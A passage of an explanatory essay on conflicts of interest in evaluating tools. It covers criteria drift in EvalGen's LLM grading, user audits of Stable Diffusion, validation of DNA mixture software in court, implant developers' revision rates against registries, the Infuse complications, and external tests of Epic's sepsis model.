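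Even if the surgeons' absence caused the whole decline, patients may not have been worse off. A patented invention may never reach a hospital, and a cited one can influence later inventors without making anyone healthier. Counting approved products comes closer to measuring benefit to patients, but the count includes products that went through the less demanding of the FDA's two main routes. Chatterji and Fabrizio acknowledge that many new devices offer small advances at a much higher price, so fewer spinal implants may have made little difference to welfare.

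Patents also miss much of what users contribute. DePuy published the reasons for its payments to 683 physicians between 2007 and 2010. It paid 217 of them for intellectual property or help with product development, but only 25% of those 217 appear as inventors on its patents. The others may have given advice that no patent records, or contributed little. Robert Steinbrook of Yale wrote in a commentary, quoted by Medical Xpress (2011), that the payments published across the industry did not show how the money related to device development.

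A surgeon who helps to design an implant may also choose implants for patients, which makes payments from manufacturers difficult to regulate. Broad restrictions on these payments reduce the temptation to favour a product, but they also reduce how much knowledge surgeons share with manufacturers. A hospital could instead let its surgeons work with manufacturers but leave the choice of supplier to colleagues whom the manufacturers do not pay.

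### Criteria that change during grading

Users can also help design the test that a product must pass. Companies that build products on language models have too many outputs to read, so they write automatic checks. Some checks are code, and others are instructions for a second language model to judge the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write these checks. EvalGen suggests criteria for the user to edit, then generates several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

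Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses the criteria without human help. They used 100 AI-written product descriptions, 49 of which were bad. EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's caught 49%, while both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. In a second task, with 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE needed five. Human input therefore improved measured accuracy in one of the two tasks. But the researchers supplied the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the result shows how well EvalGen matched its own builders' standards.

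They then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a task in which a model picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two practitioners at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them sometimes marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

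The practitioners disagreed about how well the finished checks matched their marks, rating the match from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria until they have judged some outputs. Nine volunteers and one short task are limited evidence for such a broad claim, though it will seem plausible to anyone who has marked many essays.

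Drift in the grading criteria is useful in formative work, because people discover what they care about and can correct the test, but in a summative test it allows the score to change while the model stays the same. Suppose a company will release a model only if 75% of its outputs pass. Under the rule that all entities must be proper nouns, 60 out of 100 outputs pass. The graders then relax "all" to "most", and 80 pass. They may have realised that the old rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The company can't tell which from the new score, and it can't compare that score with an older model's until someone regrades the older model's outputs under the new rule.

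Evaluators can get the benefit of drift without this problem by revising the criteria while grading one set of outputs, then fixing them before grading a new set. Someone outside the team should check the criteria before the final test, because fixing them does not make them any less lenient. If the graders then find an unexpected kind of failure, they should report it separately and add it to the next version of the test. A passing score on the fixed criteria should not oblige anyone to approve a model, and a sufficiently dangerous unexpected failure is a good reason to refuse.

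### Users who look for harm

The practitioners who used EvalGen were experienced in building products with language models. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary users, whose experience can help them notice harms that specialists overlook. It cites research by Mack and colleagues in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found that they tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely and in wheelchairs. An engineer could easily measure how often the images include wheelchairs, but might never have thought to check.

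Deng and colleagues first watched 11 people look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that makes images from text. Ten of the 11 were new to image generators. One participant asked for "An African man and his car" and then varied the country to see whether the objects in the picture changed. Participants noticed more when they tried prompts about places, jobs and hobbies they knew, but most did not think to do this until the researchers told them to. This suggests that users invited to test a tool also need some guidance on how to use what they know.

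The researchers also interviewed seven industry practitioners, then built WeAudit, a system in which users compare images side by side, report problems, and discuss and verify one another's reports. After 45 people had used it for three weeks, ten practitioners looked at the results, found the reports useful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work. Their opinion is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harms a company went on to fix. At least three of the ten had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design, so some of the praise came from people who had influenced the tool.

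Users' reports are best treated as leads for an evaluator to check. Stable Diffusion's standard interface gave the first participants eight images at a time, and a set that small can easily look biased by chance. An evaluator can generate several hundred images from the same prompt and count how often the problem appears. Because the evaluator does the counting, the user who reported the problem doesn't need to be impartial.

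### Whom to involve, and in which decisions

The research gives little direct guidance on choosing participants. Bano and Zowghi found that only two of 87 studies discussed how to identify the right users. One of the two reported that heavier involvement did not make lower-level staff, or people who used systems for routine transactions, more satisfied. That is a poor reason to leave them out of work on a safety tool, because a nurse who gets no satisfaction from taking part may still know why an alarm fails at night. It makes more sense to choose people who know things the builders don't, and to include some of those whom the tool is supposed to protect.

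Many researchers recommend involving users early, when changes are easy to make, but Bano and Zowghi found no convincing evidence that one stage is better than another. The EvalGen study gives some reason to bring users back later, because people could not state all their criteria before seeing any outputs. Researchers have paid especially little attention to testing. Of the 36 papers on methods of participation that Abelein and Paech reviewed, only one focused on checking whether the finished software worked.

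Ives and Olson proposed a scale of how much power users have over a project. It starts with no involvement, followed by symbolic involvement, where builders ask for users' views and ignore them. At higher levels, users give advice, sign off each stage, join the design team and finally control the budget. Bano and Zowghi found no empirical research on how these levels affect the result, so decisions have to be divided according to who knows what and who is likely to be biased. Users are well placed to decide where an alert should appear and which failures matter in their work. Once the criteria are fixed, it is safer to leave the measuring to outsiders.

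Approving the finished tool requires judging both whether it fits users' work and whether it is accurate. One solution is to let users reject a tool that doesn't fit their work, but not to count their approval as evidence of accuracy. If nurses refuse an alarm, the hospital loses a tool that they would probably have ignored anyway. Giving the same veto to an AI company that uses the tool on its own models would be dangerous, because the company could reject a test as impractical when it really objected to what the test might find.

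## Case reports from forensic laboratories

Unlike nurses, who can refuse an alarm that doesn't fit their work, defendants have no say in which tools a forensic laboratory uses and can only ask a court to keep the result from the jury. Programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA are a useful case because three kinds of organisation have built them. New York City's medical examiner made its own program, government laboratories in New Zealand and Australia developed STRmix, and a private company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele.

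### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

DNA analysts look at standard positions on the genome, called loci, where a short chemical pattern repeats. The number of repeats is an *allele*. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, though the two may be the same. The New York laboratory examined 15 loci, according to a 2019 court opinion, *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (FindLaw), so one person could show up to 30 alleles. If three people have handled a gun, the analyst could see a mixture of up to 90 and has to work out which ones could have come from the same person.

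Small samples make this harder, because some alleles fail to appear (*drop-out*) and stray ones may turn up (*drop-in*). In the 1990s a sample had to contain thousands of cells, but laboratories can now work with a few skin cells, as Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

*Probabilistic genotyping* software deals with this uncertainty by comparing two explanations of the sample:

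likelihood ratio = probability of the observed DNA if the suspect contributed / probability of the observed DNA if an unknown person contributed instead.

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. To calculate the ratio, the laboratory first measures the alleles, which appear as peaks on a chart. An analyst estimates how many people contributed DNA. The program then calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them together.

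Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At locus A the victim has alleles 11 and 14, the suspect has 14 and 17, and the sample shows 11, 14 and 17. If alleles never dropped out, DNA from the victim and the suspect would always give this result. An unknown person's DNA would give it only if that person had a 17 and no allele other than those three. If each of the three makes up 10% of the alleles in the population, 5% of people fit, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20.

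At locus B the victim has 9 and 10, the suspect has 12 and 15, and the sample shows 9, 10 and 12 but not 15. If the program uses a 10% dropout probability for each of the second person's alleles, the probability of this result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if that person is the suspect. It is about 0.059 if that person is unknown, counting people whose second allele also dropped out. The ratio is about 1.5.

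| Assumed chance of drop-out | Ratio at locus A | Ratio at locus B | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 40% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 33 |

The evidence at locus B points away from the suspect if drop-out is rare and towards the suspect if it is common. The sample is the same in every row, so whoever sets the drop-out rate affects the strength of the evidence.

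Butler and colleagues conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, so a laboratory can't check its result against a known answer. In casework, the laboratory doesn't know who touched the gun. In a validation study, staff know whose DNA is in each sample because they mixed it, but they still don't know whether the ratio should be 4 or 33.

Researchers can still check whether ratios are mostly above 1 for contributors and below 1 for other people. In *Internal validation of STRmix™*, Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018) also check the size of the ratios. An unrelated person who did not contribute should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. This check is hard to apply to the ratios of many millions that juries sometimes hear, because it would require many millions of comparisons with similar mixtures.

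### A laboratory that built and tested its own tool

Employees of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner invented the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and software consultants programmed it. The laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 and analysed samples for about 50 other jurisdictions, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017), a republished ProPublica report. The laboratory that invented and used FST also designed and ran the validation study of 439 mixtures that persuaded the state's forensic science commission to approve it.

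Soon after FST went into use, staff found a problem in its mathematics that could skew results. They took it offline, rewrote part of the code, ran what they called a performance check and resumed casework in mid-2011. They did not repeat the full validation or tell the commission. For years the laboratory also refused to show defence lawyers the code, which it called proprietary.

In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in a gun case. The defence's experts found a function missing from the published descriptions of FST. It removed a locus from the calculation whenever the frequencies of the alleles seen there added up to at least 97% in any of the four populations the laboratory used. Nearly everybody's alleles at such a locus are among those in the sample, so a suspect whose alleles are missing is unusual. Removing the locus may therefore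 discard good evidence that the suspect did not contribute DNA to the sample.

Caproni unsealed the code in October 2017 at ProPublica's request. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues then ran FST with the function on and off (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, 2019). The function affected 104 of the 439 mixtures in the laboratory's own validation study. The researchers compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, and concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion.

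Their own table gives only weak support for that conclusion. Of the 28,000 comparisons, 23 wrongly favoured inclusion with the function on and 23 with it off, though not the same 23. The strength of the errors did change, with the number that had a ratio of 10 or more rising from five to nine. These testers also had a stake, since they included one of the defence's experts and lawyers from two organisations that represent defendants. Still, if the function had changed a defendant's result, the defendant would have had no way of knowing.

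The laboratory defended FST. Its assistant director, Eugene Lien, said the change did not need the commission's approval because it did not alter the method. According to a 2021 court filing by New Jersey prosecutors (Elson, in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*), a subcommittee of the state commission found no merit in a complaint from defence lawyers, the laboratory's accreditor called the complaint unfounded, and the state inspector general declined to investigate. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence.

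Elson also quotes a paper co-written by STRmix's developers, which called the function "minor and largely innocuous" and said that people had found it by testing, not by reading code. Even if that is right, it supports letting outsiders run the program, which the New York laboratory had also refused to allow.

A state judge, Mark Dwyer, excluded FST evidence in 2015 and 2017. He objected that only FST's creators could fully evaluate its results, that the laboratory had tested it on clean samples although DNA from crime scenes is often degraded, and that the laboratory had used three people to represent all of Asia. He acknowledged that most New York trial judges disagreed with him.

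The laboratory had already switched from FST to STRmix in January 2017. Its director attributed the switch to changing FBI standards, not to any fault in FST. According to Elson, the laboratory kept using FST for new comparisons in cases it had first tested before 2017.

Two of Dwyer's cases show how much depends on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. In one, FST gave a ratio of 52.4 million, assuming three contributors. When the laboratory reanalysed the sample with STRmix, it counted four and, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, could not give a ratio. In the other, the first analyst counted two contributors and FST gave a ratio of 172 million. A later analyst counted three, and STRmix gave a ratio many orders of magnitude higher. So FST's results did not always overstate the case against the defendant. But counting contributors takes judgment, and hired experts'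 scores drifted towards their clients where judgment was needed.

### A demand for testers with no stake

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic evidence. It found that the developers of DNA mixture software had done most of the studies of it. PCAST thought it appropriate for developers to test their own methods, but held that other groups also had to test them to establish scientific validity. It considered STRmix and TrueAllele reliable for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. For harder mixtures it wanted more studies, conducted by or with independent groups "with no stake in the outcome".

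Many forensic scientists and prosecutors rejected the report. The National District Attorneys Association pointed out that PCAST had no forensic scientists among its members, and that its co-chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which campaigns against wrongful convictions. The objection to Lander's board seat is reasonable, because it applies PCAST's own rule to PCAST. The complaint about expertise is weaker, because the panel took advice from forensic specialists, including John Buckleton, who had developed STRmix with Jo-Anne Bright and Duncan Taylor, according to the press release *FBI Validates STRmix™ for use on up to Five-Person Mixtures*.

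Bright, Buckleton and their colleagues responded to PCAST with data from 31 laboratories, most of them government-run and including New York's. The laboratories submitted 2,825 mixtures with known contributors. Each laboratory chose its own samples, estimated the number of contributors and supplied its own settings. Staff at Buckleton's institute in New Zealand then used STRmix to compare all the mixtures with the true contributors and with about 20 million simulated profiles of other people.

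STRmix separated contributors from non-contributors less well when a mixture had more people in it or less DNA from each. Bright and colleagues regard such results as less informative but no less reliable. They conclude that the program is valid well beyond PCAST's limits, and 2,293 of the mixtures did include someone who supplied less than 20% of the DNA. However, the mixtures came from only about 350 different combinations of people, and just 14 of those combinations were in mixtures that the laboratories had judged to have five contributors.

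Analysts correctly counted the contributors in 98% of three-person DNA mixtures, 76% of four-person mixtures, 36% of five-person mixtures and none of the six-person mixtures. When they counted too few, STRmix sometimes excluded people who had contributed. In a smaller test, counting one person too many mostly lowered the likelihood ratios of true contributors and produced more weak false inclusions. Excluding a true contributor can mean missing a guilty person, though a court may still prefer that error to a false inclusion.

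Bright and colleagues say that the study met PCAST's call for developers to work with other organisations, but it did so only in part. The developers did not choose the samples or remove any results, which is a real safeguard. The laboratories had not built STRmix, but 28 of the 31 had a stake in its success because they already used it in casework, and a bad result could have cast doubt on evidence they had given in court.

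The study may also make STRmix look better than it is in daily use. When a known contributor got a surprisingly low ratio, the researchers looked for the cause. They corrected human errors, such as a wrong reference profile, and left out loci where the instrument had failed to separate two alleles. This is a sensible way to test what the software can do, but in casework nobody knows who the contributors are, so a wrong exclusion may not prompt a second look.

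### Why the user has to take part

Independent testers could not have done this work without the laboratories. STRmix needs settings specific to each laboratory, such as how tall a peak must be to count and how often stray alleles appear. The 31 laboratories used eight different chemical kits and two types of instrument, so a developer's test in New Zealand cannot show that a laboratory in Texas has set up the program properly.

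The New York case with four contributors illustrates the same point. Dwyer wrote that STRmix could not assess a four-person mixture, but Bright and colleagues used it on hundreds. The limit probably came from what the New York laboratory had validated, not from the program.

Butler and colleagues divide responsibility between the providers and users of information. The provider explains what the data mean, but only an informed user can judge whether they are good enough for a particular purpose, so a laboratory that buys software still has to test it on samples like those in its own cases. Operators must therefore take part in evaluation, but their judgment of accuracy is not final.

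### Two programs and one drug package

PCAST had also asked when and why one method gives a very different answer from another, a question that Bright and colleagues left for later work. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal criminal case in which experts analysed the same item with both STRmix and TrueAllele. Both results supported the view that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the item. The likelihood ratio in favour of that view was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population. On the New York laboratory's verbal scale, 24 is "moderate" support and anything above 1,000 is "very strong".

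People connected with each program replied that the inputs had differed. According to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*, TrueAllele can use all the peaks, whereas STRmix uses a height threshold. In *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* (2023), Kalafut, Curran, Buckleton and colleagues found that the outputs became more similar when the inputs did.

This explains at least part of the gap, but it doesn't settle which number a court should use. The threshold is one of the choices a laboratory makes when it uses STRmix, so a jury that heard only the STRmix result would have heard 24. Thompson concludes that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that laboratories should test the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

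Outsiders have had trouble testing TrueAllele's assumptions. In February 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the program's source code under a protective order. The court noted that Mark Perlin, of the company behind TrueAllele, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers on the program's reliability and advised on the seventh. Elson objected that Perlin had co-authors and that peer review opens a developer's work to challenge. But as Elson describes it, peer review involves at least two anonymous scientists reading the paper and assessing its merits. They don't run the program, so peer review is a weak substitute for an independent test.

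### NIST's case for open data

NIST set out to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, using evidence that anyone could check. In its 2021 draft, as quoted by HSToday, NIST reported that too little data was publicly available for an outside assessment. Laboratories objected that they had plenty of validation data, which accreditors had already reviewed, and invited NIST to look at it privately.

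NIST declined to conduct a private review. In the final version of December 2024, Butler and colleagues explain that such a review would only have replaced trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. They propose instead publishing the data in enough detail for anyone to check the conclusions. This reduces the need to find an evaluator with no stake, which is useful in a small field where the people who know most have often built or used the tools.

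The final version still finds that public validation data lack necessary details, including protocols and test conditions. Butler and colleagues also decided that they could not give an overall verdict on the reliability of likelihood ratios even with better data, because no true ratio exists. They call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but say that a laboratory must support each use with tests on known samples of similar complexity. They also found that analysts' proficiency tests mostly involve DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures, which are much easier to interpret than the disputed cases.

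Kalafut (2022) presented another STRmix study in direct response to NIST's draft. It involved eight laboratories, 115 mixtures and more than 61 million likelihood ratios, and examined how consistent the program is. This is useful to know, but laboratories running the same program could agree with one another and still share its errors.

### Counting inconclusive answers

PCAST also examined methods in which people compare patterns by eye, such as the marks a gun leaves on a bullet. It held that only well-designed "black box" studies could establish how often examiners are wrong. In such a study, examiners compare samples whose origin the researchers know, and the researchers score the answers without asking how the examiners reached them.

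The US Justice Department, which prosecutes cases and runs its own forensic laboratories, rejected this claim in a statement that Elson reproduces. It said it was responding formally because courts had begun to cite PCAST's report when limiting firearms evidence. It argued that examiners observe patterns rather than measure them, and state their conclusions in words such as "source identification", "source exclusion" or "inconclusive". But whether or not a comparison counts as measurement, an examiner can still link a bullet to the wrong gun, and a court needs some idea of how often that happens.

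The "inconclusive" category makes the error rate hard to define. In an invented example, examiners make 1,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They wrongly report 10 matches, correctly exclude 590 and call 400 inconclusive.

| How the researchers treat inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 10 / 600 | 1.7% |
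| As errors | 410 / 1,000 | 41% |

Missing answers can also change the rate. If the researchers had sent out 1,500 comparisons and examiners had returned only 1,000, the other 500 might have been the harder ones. If those 500 had included 20 more false matches, the lowest figure in the table would double to 2%.

"Inconclusive" is sometimes the right answer, because a damaged bullet may carry too few marks to support any other. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error would reward guessing, but accepting them all would let examiners avoid mistakes by declining every difficult comparison. One solution is for people who are not taking the test to decide beforehand which samples carry enough marks for a definite answer.

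Researchers should also compare the share of inconclusive answers in the study with the share in casework. If the same examiners called 40% of comparable samples inconclusive in the study but only 10% in casework, they would be giving definite answers in court on the kind of evidence they had called inconclusive in the study. The 1% error rate would then be a poor guide to how often those answers are wrong.

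## Case reports and registries from medical devices

A forensic laboratory seldom learns whether its likelihood ratio was right. Surgeons get better feedback on an artificial hip, because a patient whose hip fails often needs a second operation, called a revision. Several countries record both first replacements and revisions in national registries. The registry for England, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Isle of Man probably captures over 95% of first hip and knee replacements and 90% of revisions (Evans, Blom and colleagues, 2020, *Factors associated with implant survival following total hip replacement surgery*).

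Hip implants are not safety tools, but they raise the same question because the surgeons who design one often also operate with it and publish the results. A registry provides an outside check. It covers nearly every patient, including those whose cases would not have been published, and it records revision surgery even when a different hospital performs it.

### Revision rates from designers and registries

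*Impact of implant developers on published outcome and reproducibility* (2011) compared the revision rates in journal articles with those in registries, adjusting for the number of operations and the length of follow-up. For about half of the implants, the two rates differed by enough to matter to patients. Where the published rate was far below the registry rate, the institution that developed the implant had usually supplied between 39% and 100% of the published data. Where developers had supplied less than 25%, the published rate was usually close to the registry rate.

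For three of nine European implants, the developers' results also differed significantly from the registries'. But outsiders had published much more about the European implants than about the American ones, so a reader who pooled all the studies could usually see that the developers' figures were unusual. Developers' studies were therefore most misleading when few other studies existed.

Labek, Frischhut and colleagues (2011) examined one American implant in *Outcome of the cementless Taperloc stem*. The stem is the part of an artificial hip that goes into the thigh bone. They counted revisions per 100 implant-years, where an implant-year is one implant followed for one year. At a rate of 1, about 10% of implants need a revision within ten years.

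| Source of data | Operations | Revisions | Revisions per 100 implant-years | Approximate share revised after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothman Institute, Philadelphia | 859 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| Other clinical studies | 1,070 | 32 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| Australian registry | 1,638 | 30 | 0.57 | 5.7% |

Labek and colleagues identified the Rothman Institute as the developer's hospital. The registry's revision rate was 9.5 times the institute's (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 35). The interval is wide because the institute reported only four revisions. Some of the institute's patients may also appear in more than one article. The registry figure is partly an estimate, since the Australian report did not show which part of the hip surgeons had replaced. Average follow-up was 3.2 years in the registry and about eight years in the clinical studies. If stems tend to fail soon after the operation,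 the shorter follow-up would make the registry's yearly rate look worse.

A more basic objection is that the Rothman Institute may not have developed the stem. In a letter to the journal, Jeffrey McLaughlin (2011) wrote that William Kennedy of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, designed it. McLaughlin directed the centre that bears Kennedy's name and co-wrote four of the studies that Labek counted as independent. If he is right, the developer's centre reported worse results than outsiders did, with 23 revisions in 6,317 implant-years, or 0.36 per 100 implant-years, compared with a combined rate of 0.13 in the remaining clinical studies.

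Labek replied that the manufacturer's website had named Richard Rothman as an inventor before removing the reference, and that Kennedy was not an author of any of the four studies. He also pointed out that the Kennedy centre's website advertised a revision rate below 1% after 26 years, far better than McLaughlin's own articles suggested. The Rothman Institute's results were much better than the registry's, whoever designed the stem, but it is unclear whether they reflect a developer effect.

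### Are designers better at using their own implants?

Designers may get good results because they are skilled with their own device. They know how to fit it, they choose suitable patients, and they may have designed it around the instruments and routines of their own hospital. This is the high fidelity view applied to implants. Labek and colleagues looked for an upper limit on how much difference skill could make. In Sweden and Denmark, revision rates at outlying departments differed from the national average by a factor of up to three. They therefore accepted that skill, patients and local practice might explain up to a threefold difference between datasets, but not a ratio of 9.5. The test is sensible, but the confidence interval for the ratio starts barely above three, and they expected hospitals in the United States to vary more than Scandinavian ones.

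Evans and colleagues tested more directly whether surgeons' skill or their choice of implant explained low revision rates. The Royal Devon & Exeter hospital in England uses a single type of stem, the Exeter V40, for all routine patients. Surgeons there revised an estimated 1.7% of hips, compared with 2.9% in the rest of England and Wales. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared only hips with the same combinations of stem and socket. The Exeter hospital's hips then lasted an average of 0.02 years (about a week) longer over nearly 14 years, which could be due to chance.

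The good results at the Exeter hospital seem to come from the implants. Eighty-three different surgeons led the operations, and senior surgeons performed only 48% of them, compared with 83% elsewhere. Some of the researchers worked at the hospital, but they used data from the national registry and credited the implants rather than their colleagues' skill. They could not rule out that better surgeons elsewhere also choose better implants.

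Knee replacements may be different, because an analysis of the Australian registry suggested that the surgeon matters more than the implant (Healio, *Role of surgeon may affect revision rate after TKA more than choice*, 2023). *What are the relative associations of surgeon performance* (2025) points out that registries have rarely analysed surgeons' contribution, so there is little research to settle the question.

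Healio's *Study supports validity of survivorship findings reported by implant designers* (2012) describes how Hany Bedair of Massachusetts General Hospital compared designers' results for 15 hip and knee implants with national registries covering Australia, New Zealand, Sweden, and England and Wales. In 12 of 38 comparisons, the designers reported a higher share of implants still in place after five years than the registries did. Bedair called the designers' results believable because most comparisons showed no difference and the registries disagreed with one another just as often, in 38% of cases.

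But if designers' results differed from the registries' only because countries differ, designers should sometimes have reported worse results than the registries, and they never did. A small series of patients can also fail to show a real difference. Bedair's stronger point is that two implants accounted for eight of the 12 discrepancies, which suggests a serious problem with a few implants and a small one, or none, with the rest.

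A patient whose surgeon did not design the implant should rely on the registry rather than the designers' figures, which may be biased or may reflect exceptional skill that the patient's surgeon lacks. However, registries count revisions, so a painful hip that nobody operates on again looks like a success. The surgeon helps decide whether to operate again, and one who designed the implant may be slower to conclude that it has failed.

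### Infuse and the missing complications

A count of second operations would also have missed many of the harms that critics attributed to Infuse, a bone-growth product made by the American company Medtronic. Infuse is a collagen sponge soaked in rhBMP-2, a manufactured version of a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons pack it into metal cages between two vertebrae so that the bones fuse. The older method uses bone from the patient's hip, which leaves a second wound. The FDA first approved Infuse in 2002, for fusing two vertebrae from the front of the body, according to *A Critical Review of Commercial Collagen-Based Scaffolds in Bone Regeneration*.

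Surgeons with financial ties to Medtronic ran the early trials. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* describes what followed. From 2006, other studies reported side effects that the early trials had not mentioned. In July 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck, a use the agency had not approved. In 2011 Eugene Carragee and colleagues compared the complications in the original trial articles with those in FDA documents and later studies, and argued that the articles had greatly understated the risks. The Senate Finance Committee began an inquiry the same year. It found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting, editing and shaping articles by its surgeon consultants.

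The patent records suggest that surgeons can be valuable inventors, and a company that wants to improve a spinal product has good reason to pay some of them for advice. But the surgeons in this case also reported on whether the product was safe, and the company was involved in those reports.

Medtronic then gave its data on individual patients to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, which had two outside teams analyse them separately. Both published in 2013. The University of York team found that Infuse made fusion somewhat more likely than a bone graft did. Infuse also reduced pain after two years, but by too little for patients to notice much, and patients had more pain soon after surgery. Cancer was more common with Infuse, but there were too few cases for a firm conclusion. The Oregon Health & Science University team found no real advantage over a bone graft and was more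 worried about cancer, although it too had few cases. It also concluded that the early articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms.

These results supported the critics' main charge, that surgeons who relied on the journals had got too favourable a picture. They weakened the criticism of the product itself, because Infuse fused bones about as well as the standard treatment or slightly better, and evidence for its most alarming possible harm was limited. A patient who particularly wanted to avoid a second wound might still have had reason to choose it.

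The two teams differed on fusion partly because of how they grouped the trials. According to *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, both analysed the same 11 randomised trials. One team pooled them across surgical approaches and added a twelfth trial that industry had not sponsored. The other analysed each approach separately and had enough data to pool results for only two of the four. Neither choice is unreasonable, but with a single independent team, readers would not have seen how much the answer depended on such choices.

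Any outside evaluator who reanalyses a company's records is also limited by how the data were collected. The teams could find complications that the trial investigators had recorded but left out of the articles, but they could not find unrecorded complications or change which patients had been enrolled. The trial without industry funding did not overcome this limit. It recorded harms differently and without their timing, so the team that had included it left it out of the analysis of harms.

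### Epic's sepsis alarm

Hospital sepsis alarms let us examine co-design more closely, because some came from a software company and others from hospital staff. Researchers usually report the alarms' accuracy as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that an alarm scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect alarm has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

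Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The alarm went off for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

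Epic disputed the study, and the two sides' results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Singh's argument is stronger, because an alarm can do well on Epic's definition by flagging patients who don't need one, since their doctors already suspect sepsis.

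Later tests confirmed that the first version was weak. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with over 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

The same review found that Epic's index for predicting which patients will deteriorate performed almost as well in outside tests as Epic had reported, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.80. The gap was much larger for Epic's score for predicting death, at 0.76 compared with 0.89. However, two of the three outside studies of that score covered only cancer patients, whose deaths may be harder to predict. In the third, of people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82.

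Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time, outside researchers broadly confirmed the company's figures. Wong and Singh, who had criticised the first version, both co-wrote the study, which makes the favourable result more convincing.

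The new version still raises many false alarms. When hospitals set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The accuracy figures also leave out some of the hardest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. A hospital that wants to know how many cases the alarm will miss should count those patients as missed.

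The alarm was already in use in these hospitals, which could have inflated its score. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, with its scores hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test. Doctors often order this blood test because they already suspect sepsis, so the alarm is less accurate at the stage when it could give them new information.

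### Sepsis Watch and TREWS

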